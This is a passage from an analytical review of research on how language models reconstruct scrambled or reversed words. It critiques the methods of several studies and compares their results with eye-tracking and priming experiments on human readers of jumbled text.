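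In the earliest layer, the vectors of scrambled words were unrelated to those of the originals, but they became more similar in later layers. The similarity score ended close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing all the surrounding words lowered the score only slightly, and the score did not depend more on context when the word was badly scrambled. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the form of the word.

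This conclusion is limited by where they measured. Llama models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In one test sentence, a football team has a "good relatinioshp with the dictator". The words "with the dictator" are a useful clue, but they come too late to affect the score. The model could still use them when it later answers a question. Long words also retain many clues to their identity when misspelled, so context might matter more for short ones, such as "form" and "from".

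A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated words. In the largest model, the score for badly scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets these words as something else. The later layers may instead be preparing to predict the next word, so their vectors contain less information about the current one.

To validate the score, the researchers compared the same word at two levels of scrambling and checked whether the score fell when the model's predictions about how the text continues changed. When the levels differed greatly, it did in nearly every pair. But heavier scrambling would be expected both to lower the score and to change the predictions. A stricter check would compare different words scrambled by the same amount, to see whether those with higher scores also disturb the predictions less.

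Their analysis of attention has a similar weakness. Attention moves information from one token to another within a model, and its separate units are called heads. Wang and colleagues found heads that concentrate on the pieces of a scrambled word, and total attention to these pieces rose with the amount of scrambling. But an unscrambled word in this experiment has only one piece, so part of the rise may come from adding up attention over more pieces.

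### Restoration that is never written down

Zhuo and colleagues provide behavioural evidence that models can put words together from their letters without writing them out first. They gave models uncorrupted maths problems split into one character per token, so the models received every letter in order but no whole words.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
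| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |

In its responses, Qwen3-32B neither mentioned the unusual tokens nor rebuilt the problem before solving it. It must therefore have combined the letters into usable information internally, at least for the parts of each problem it needed. Performance fell much more in the smallest models, so this ability seems to depend on model size.

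Problems containing invisible characters provide similar evidence, though some of the answers may come from memory. Llama-3.1-70B solved only a few of these problems without help, and it solved about nine in ten of those few without writing out the restored text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the lack of a written restoration is weak evidence that the model did not restore the text.

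Zhuo and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for clean and noisy versions of the same problem. In most layers of Qwen3-30B, the similarity was above 0.6. In one problem they followed word by word, the similarity fell as the noisy text grew longer, which fits the finding that longer noisy problems are harder to solve. In Qwen3-14B, some attention heads attended mostly to the real characters rather than the noise.

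Those heads also show why such measurements need care. The researchers observed them on text that had three invisible characters after each real one, a level of noise at which the related Qwen3-30B solved less than 3 percent of the problems. Some parts of a network can evidently separate much of the text from the noise while the network still fails to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf note more generally that researchers can find a feature inside a network that contributes little to what the network does.

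The internal measurements in *Mind Scramble* bear less directly on the question. Yu and colleagues report how similar the vectors for clean and scrambled texts are, and describe this as evidence about an encoder. But these vectors came from a separate embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector, not from the models that solved and restored the problems. The similarities measure how much scrambling changes a text's vector in that program, and the effect on GPT-4o's or Llama's processing of the text may differ.

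To show that a model uses a reconstructed word, researchers would have to change the reconstruction and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a problem mentions "eevlen" players. While the model processes it, the experimenter replaces the internal vectors for "eevlen" with those for a scrambled "twelve" and leaves the rest of the input alone. If the model then solves the problem as though there were twelve players, its answer depended on those vectors. If it still calculates with eleven, it must have taken the number from somewhere else, even if the original vectors closely resembled those for "eleven".

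## Whether models that behave like human readers read like them

A model that internally recovers "eleven" from "eevlen" does not necessarily do so the way people do. Yu and colleagues ask whether language models have human-like processes for reading and understanding text. Answering this requires an accurate account of how people read jumbled words. The results of experiments on people differ from what the internet meme claims and from the summaries in some papers about language models.

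### What jumbled letters do to human readers

Graham Rawlinson summarised the 1976 thesis behind the meme in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, which Davis quotes. He wrote that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' ability to understand a text, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page. That reader apparently understood the text without noticing most of the errors.

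Later experiments also measured reading speed and found that transposed letters slowed readers down. Rayner and colleagues had 30 students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded their fixations, the pauses between eye movements. The researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word of five letters or more, about 40 percent of all words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation | Backward eye movements |
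|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms | 15.0% |
| Inner | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms | 17.6% |
| Last two | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms | 17.5% |
| First two | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms | 21.5% |

Swapping inner letters added about 12 percent to the reading time per word, and swapping the first two letters added 56 percent. Rayner and colleagues expect reading to slow more when every word is jumbled.

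The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half said they had not understood a few words. This resembles the difference between completion and perception tests, since a student can answer a question about a sentence without working out every word.

A later study, *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019), suggests that readers recognise more of the words than this implies. In it, 20 young and 20 older adults read similar sentences and answered 94 percent of the questions correctly. Afterwards, they looked at the sentences again and circled every word they did not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled no jumbled words, and nobody circled more than two. The readers did circle nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam", so they were taking the task seriously. Their results may differ from those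 of the Durham students because they saw the words a second time and had been told beforehand that letters might be mixed up. Swaps at the start of words again slowed reading most, and inner swaps slowed it least.

Replacing letters harms reading far more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem"), tripled when the replacements looked different ("prkylem"), and quadrupled when different-looking letters were at the start ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the replacements were similar-looking inner letters. Readers therefore depend heavily on which letters a word contains, and context cannot fully make up for wrong ones.

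Priming experiments, such as the one with "uhser" and "ushre", also show how much information a word keeps when its letters are swapped. Perea and Lupker found that "jugde" can prime "COURT", so the jumbled string must have activated something about the meaning of "judge". Warrington and colleagues note that strings with swapped letters are better primes than strings with replaced letters.

Davis says the famous paragraph is also easy to read because its content is predictable, and because its jumbled words tend to keep their sound ("toatl" rather than "ttaol") and do not spell other words. He warns that a jumbled text may feel easier or harder to read than eye tracking shows it to be. Researchers' own experience of reading a scrambled sentence is therefore a poor substitute for testing people.

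### The argument from analogy

The University of Colorado Boulder's *Sramcbled wrods* (2026), a popular article, notes that computers can now unscramble words very accurately and concludes that machines and humans "rely on similar principles". Yu and colleagues make a more detailed comparison. They find that scrambling slightly lowers models' accuracy and makes them use more tokens and time, and they call this behaviour human-like. The argument that such comparisons invite has four steps:

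1. People can read jumbled text, at a cost that depends on how it is jumbled.
2. Language models show the same pattern.
3. Similar patterns have similar causes.
4. Language models therefore read jumbled text as people do.

Yu and colleagues do not accept this conclusion. They think models outwardly behave like people, but that the models' abilities are statistical and their "cognitive process" is different. The researchers' comparison still depends on the claim that the outward patterns match.

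The reading experiments support the claim about people, at least when neighbouring letters are swapped in some of the words. They provide much less evidence about text in which the letters of every word are thoroughly shuffled, which many experiments on models use.

### Whether the patterns match

The most direct way to compare people with models is to give both the same test. Yu and colleagues chart the scores of humans, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with clean and scrambled text. However, they don't describe the participants or procedure behind the human scores, or give a source for them. The human score for clean passages might come from the label check in the BoolQ paper, but that check did not involve scrambled passages. Until the source of the human scores is known, the chart is not evidence of how people perform.

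The effects of letter position on models and people can be compared indirectly. In Yu and colleagues' average scores on maths problems, damage to the start of a word was more harmful than damage to the end, as it is for people. But shuffling inner letters was the most harmful for models, whereas swapping inner letters is the least harmful for people. Shuffling inner letters was more harmful than damage to the start in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets.

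This doesn't prove that models differ from people, because the amount of damage to the words also differs. Rayner and colleagues swapped one pair of letters in each affected word, wherever the pair was. But shuffling all the inner letters of "manslaughter" can move ten letters, while rearranging its start moves only a few. Testing models on Rayner's sentences would remove this problem.

The experiments also measure different things. People who read jumbled text at their own pace slow down but stay mostly accurate. A model that must answer immediately cannot spend longer on a difficult word, so difficulty is more likely to reduce its accuracy. The method in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading* (Pelli and Tillman, 2007) would make the comparison fairer. Pelli and Tillman showed people one word at a time and adjusted the pace until each reader got 80 percent of the words right. If researchers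 showed jumbled words at a fixed pace, people would lose accuracy too, and researchers could compare that loss with a model's.

Reversed words provide the clearest sign of a mismatch between models and human readers. GPT-4o solved 68 percent of the maths problems when every word was spelled backwards. None of the reading experiments described here tested people on such text, but swapping just the first two letters of some words reduced the students' reading speed by more than a third. Reversal moves the first and last letters of every word, so people would probably have to decipher it slowly.

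Models also differ greatly from one another. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, solved hardly any of the reversed problems. Anyone who claims that models share the human pattern therefore has to specify which models and which kind of damage.

### Tokens and eye movements

Yu and colleagues measure effort in tokens, which suggests a parallel with eye movements. When the first letters of words were swapped, the students made 25 percent more fixations, and each lasted about 10 percent longer. Scrambled prompts contain more tokens and take longer to process, so token counts and fixations seem to rise together.

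But the tokenizer determines the number of tokens in the prompt before the model processes any of them. It would split "doctro" into the same pieces even if the model processed the word easily or ignored it. A reader's fixations, by contrast, happen during reading and depend partly on how well the reading is going.

With the byte-level tokenizer that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, swapping characters adds no tokens, so it adds no effort if effort is measured by token count. Typing errors still lowered the model's accuracy. Running time is little better as a measure, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, and a longer prompt takes more time whether or not it is harder to understand.

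Response length is a more promising measure, since a model can write more when it has trouble. But some models are wordier than others, and a model that first writes out a clean copy of the problem will use more tokens even if the copying was easy. An experimenter could give the model one token per character, as Zhuo and colleagues did, so that "rpoblem" and "porblem" have the same number of tokens in the prompt. If the model consistently reasoned for longer about text with swaps at the start of words, that would be a closer parallel to the students' reading times.

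### Similar patterns with different causes

A model and a human reader could behave identically for different reasons. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2017 network by Sakaguchi and colleagues whose input encodes the first and last letters of each word separately but treats the inner letters as an unordered collection. The network receives the same input for "problem" and "porblem", so shuffling inner letters cannot affect it. It fits the meme about scrambled words better than people do, because people read more slowly when inner letters are out of order.

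The importance of first letters could come from the language itself. Warrington and colleagues mention that initial letters may help readers by narrowing down the candidate words. If the start of an English word reveals more about which word it is than the end does, any system that uses letters efficiently will perform worse when the start is damaged than when the end is, however it works internally.

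Tokenisation could have the same effect in models. When the last two letters of "doctor" are swapped, GPT-4o's tokeniser still produces the fragment "doct", which is a good clue to the word. Swapping the first two letters removes that fragment. If models recognise words more easily when the beginning is intact, the cause might therefore be how the tokeniser divides words, which has no counterpart in human reading.

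Letters are harder to see when they have neighbours on both sides, which psychologists call crowding. The first and last letters of a word each have a space on one side, so they are easier to see. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rebecca Johnson and Morgan Eisler filled the spaces between words with the # symbol. The first letter was still more important than the inner ones, but the last letter lost its advantage. This suggests that people rely on last letters largely because the space beside them makes them easier to see. A language model that receives only tokens doesn't see letters, so if it also relies on last letters, the cause must be different.

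The University of Colorado Boulder's comparison is easier to defend because it makes only the general claim that people and machines both weigh patterns and probabilities. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later page from Davis's unit, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes a computer model of human reading by Dennis Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita that works on a similar principle. The model accumulates uncertain evidence and stops when it has enough. If the evidence for the letters of "read" is good but their order could be either "read" or "raed", the model can identify the word without more evidence, because only "read" is a word. The model can read the meme and can also detect that "raed" is misspelled.

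Language models may well combine uncertain evidence in a way similar to human readers, but so does a spell-checker that ranks corrections by probability. A similarity this general shows that the systems solve a similar problem, not that they use the same process.

### What papers on models report about human reading

The comparison also depends on correctly describing how people read. Yu and colleagues emphasise the overall shape of words, as do Wang and colleagues in their study of how models reconstruct scrambled words. Several of the sources they cite do not support their claims.

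| Claim about people | Source cited | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise words mainly by matching their overall shape (Wang and colleagues) | Kevin Larson | Psychologists moved from word shape to letter recognition |
| The perception of whole shapes helps people understand scrambled text (Yu and colleagues) | Rayner and colleagues, among others | The specific letters of a word are critical |
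| Recognition remains stable if the first and last letters stay in place (Wang and colleagues) | Rayner and colleagues, among others | Jumbled letters always have a cost |
| With extreme scrambling, brain regions such as the prefrontal cortex help infer words from context (Wang and colleagues) | Rayner and colleagues | Eye movements and comprehension with mild swaps, and no measurements of the brain |

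The first of these is nearly the opposite of what its source concludes. *The Science of Word Recognition* (Larson, 2005) explains why psychologists abandoned the word-shape model and urges typographers to do the same. Word shape here means the outline formed by a word's tall letters, such as "d", its hanging letters, such as "p", and the letters that are neither. Some evidence supported the model. For example, proofreaders missed 13 percent of misspellings that kept a word's outline ("tesf" for "test"), compared with 7 percent of those that changed it ("tesc").

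A 1975 experiment by Rayner separated the effect of a word's outline from the effect of its letters. A computer displayed a string in a sentence and changed it to "chart" while the reader's eyes were jumping towards it, so the reader never noticed the change. Readers looked at "chart" for 210 milliseconds if it had been there all along. They looked at it for 240 milliseconds if it had replaced "chovt", which has a similar outline and some of the same letters; 280 if it had replaced "chyft", which has some of the same letters but a different outline; and 300 if it had replaced "ebovf", which has a similar outline but none of the same letters. Readers were as fast after "CHART" in capitals as when nothing had changed, although the outline was completely different, so they had evidently picked up the letters themselves.

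Pelli and Tillman measured how much each kind of information contributes to reading speed. They gave 11 people passages from a murder mystery and removed letter information by substituting similar-looking letters, shape by aLtErNaTiNg capitals, and context by shuffling the words. They tested every combination and fitted a simple sum:

reading speed = L + W + S

On average, letters (L) contributed 245 words per minute (62 percent), sentence context (S) 87 (22 percent) and word shape (W) 64 (16 percent).

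Davis's original page gives word shape a larger role, noting that mixed capitals slow people down. But he also notes that jumbling letters changes a word's outline, as in "slove" for "solve", so shape doesn't naturally explain how people read jumbled words. The unit's later page concludes that people generally identify the letters separately and then combine them, but says the debate is far from over.

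Pelli and Tillman's results also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that people rely more on context as a word's form deteriorates, whereas Llama models keep relying on form. Shuffling the words slowed Pelli and Tillman's readers by 110 words per minute when the letters were intact, but by only 42 when the letters had been replaced, so context did not contribute more to speed when letters were unreliable. This does not refute the claim, because replacing letters is different from jumbling them and reading speed is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' internal score. However, Wang and colleagues tested only models, not people.

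The analogy between models and human readers is a little more plausible under the corrected account of human reading, in which people identify letters and assemble them into words. A model that receives text as tokens also assembles words from fragments, which is at least the same general kind of process. Such a model has no access to a word's outline, so if people read mainly by outline, its process would have to be very different from theirs.

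### The claim that each model has a "cognitive pattern"

Yu and colleagues also report that every model has a unique "cognitive pattern" that stays the same across tasks, much as each person has their own. They base this on heatmaps, coloured grids of values calculated from a model's hidden layers. Two heatmaps of the same model had a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but the researchers compared different models only by eye.

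A cosine of 0.9994 may be very weak evidence that two grids agree, because the cosine is high whenever all their values are positive and close together, even if the grids are unrelated. For example, two large grids filled with random values between 0.9 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.999. Subtracting each grid's average before comparing them would largely remove this effect.

The researchers would also have to calculate the similarity between models to show that the patterns are unique to each model. If they are, one model's heatmaps on different tasks should resemble each other more than different models' heatmaps on the same task. A good test would be to use heatmaps from some tasks to identify which model produced a heatmap from a new task.

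Even a reliable fingerprint might have nothing to do with cognition. Models differ in how many layers they have and how they scale their internal vectors, and these differences could produce a recognisable pattern on any task. The word "cognitive" would be justified only if the pattern predicted something about behaviour, such as which kinds of scrambling a model handles badly.

Pelli and Tillman found surprisingly little variation in how much their 11 readers relied on letters, shape and context, although the readers differed considerably in speed. People may have distinctive patterns in other respects, but a comparison with models would have to measure those patterns.

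### Evidence that would support a shared process

Researchers could start by giving people and models the same sentences, with the same letter swaps and equivalent instructions. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (2024) shows how carefully psychologists construct such sentences. The researchers put six-letter words such as "monkey" in neutral sentences that 18 other people had rated for naturalness. They compared the correct spelling with "mnokey", which swaps two letters, and "mrekey", which replaces the same two. Both misspellings are in the same place, so if "mrekey" causes more trouble than "mnokey", readers must be using the identity of the displaced letters.

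Two readers can have the same accuracy but fail on different words, so the next step would be to compare their errors. If each reader gets 80 percent of the words right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent by chance. Only agreement well above this would suggest that they find the same words difficult, and word length or rarity could still be the reason.

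When corrupted text is ambiguous and has no single right reading, people and models cannot agree on one merely because both are accurate. Davis reports a sentence by Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, the shapers had points and pleats, or the seraphs had pintos and petals. People and models might still choose the same reading because both prefer common words, so the experimenter would need many such sentences and a way to account for word frequency.

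Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, show what a more convincing comparison looks like. They wanted to explain why "FOGRET" is easier to recognise as "FORGET" than "OFRGET" is. People searched for an odd letter among copies of another, and the search times showed how similar each pair of letters looked. From these, the researchers built ten artificial neurons that respond to the shapes of single letters. A neuron's response to a pair of letters is a weighted sum:

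response to AB = w₁ × response to A + w₂ × response to B

If the two weights were equal, AB and BA would produce the same response, so the difference between the weights makes the neuron sensitive to order.

After the researchers fitted the weights, the model's predictions for 1,176 searches with two-letter strings correlated at 0.85 with the human results. The consistency among people was 0.90, so there was little left to explain. With six-letter strings, the model outperformed a measure based on edit distance, and it helped explain how people respond to jumbled words when deciding whether a string is a real word. The model has no whole-word detectors, and *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* notes that such models predicted the results equally well for real words and other strings. If readers had whole-word detectors, the predictions for real words should have been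 worse.

Yu and colleagues cite this work but do not test language models in this way. To support the claim that GPT-4o reads jumbled words as people do, researchers would have to show that its difficulty with each word predicts people's difficulty with the same word. These predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on simple measures such as word length, word frequency and edit distance, and nearly as accurate as predictions based on another group of people.

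Experiments are most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Rayner and colleagues report that "susnhine" is harder for people to read than "sunhsine", because the swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine". A model might show the same effect just because its tokenizer keeps "sun" intact in the easier version. Giving the model one token per character would rule out that explanation. If the effect persisted across many similar words, the model would probably be using the parts of words in some way, as people do.

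Letter shape should affect people's reading more than models'. People read "pncblem" faster than "prkylem" because the new letters look like the ones they replace. A model that receives only text has no direct information about what letters look like, so it should show little or no such advantage unless it has learned from errors in scanned text which letters look alike. A model could therefore use word parts as people do but differ from them in its use of letter shapes. Finding this would be more useful than a general judgment about whether the model reads "like a human".

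### Using the likeness to generate hypotheses

The comparison can be useful even if people and models read in different ways. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* used simulations of artificial networks to propose a precise hypothesis about how a circuit in the brain distinguishes words such as "from" and "form" across fonts, sizes and positions. Researchers can test this hypothesis on people even if the network does not work exactly like a brain.

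If damage to the start of words harms both people and models more than damage to the end, Yu and colleagues' comparison gives researchers a reason to investigate whether English spelling is responsible. Comparing languages could help. Hadas Velan and Ram Frost found in 2007 that swapped letters disrupt reading far more in Hebrew than in English, probably because many Hebrew words share the same few consonants in a different order. Researchers could give a language model matched English and Hebrew sentences with swapped letters, using one token per character. If the model also lost more accuracy in Hebrew, the structure of the languages could explain the difference in both people and models, even if people and models read in very different ways.
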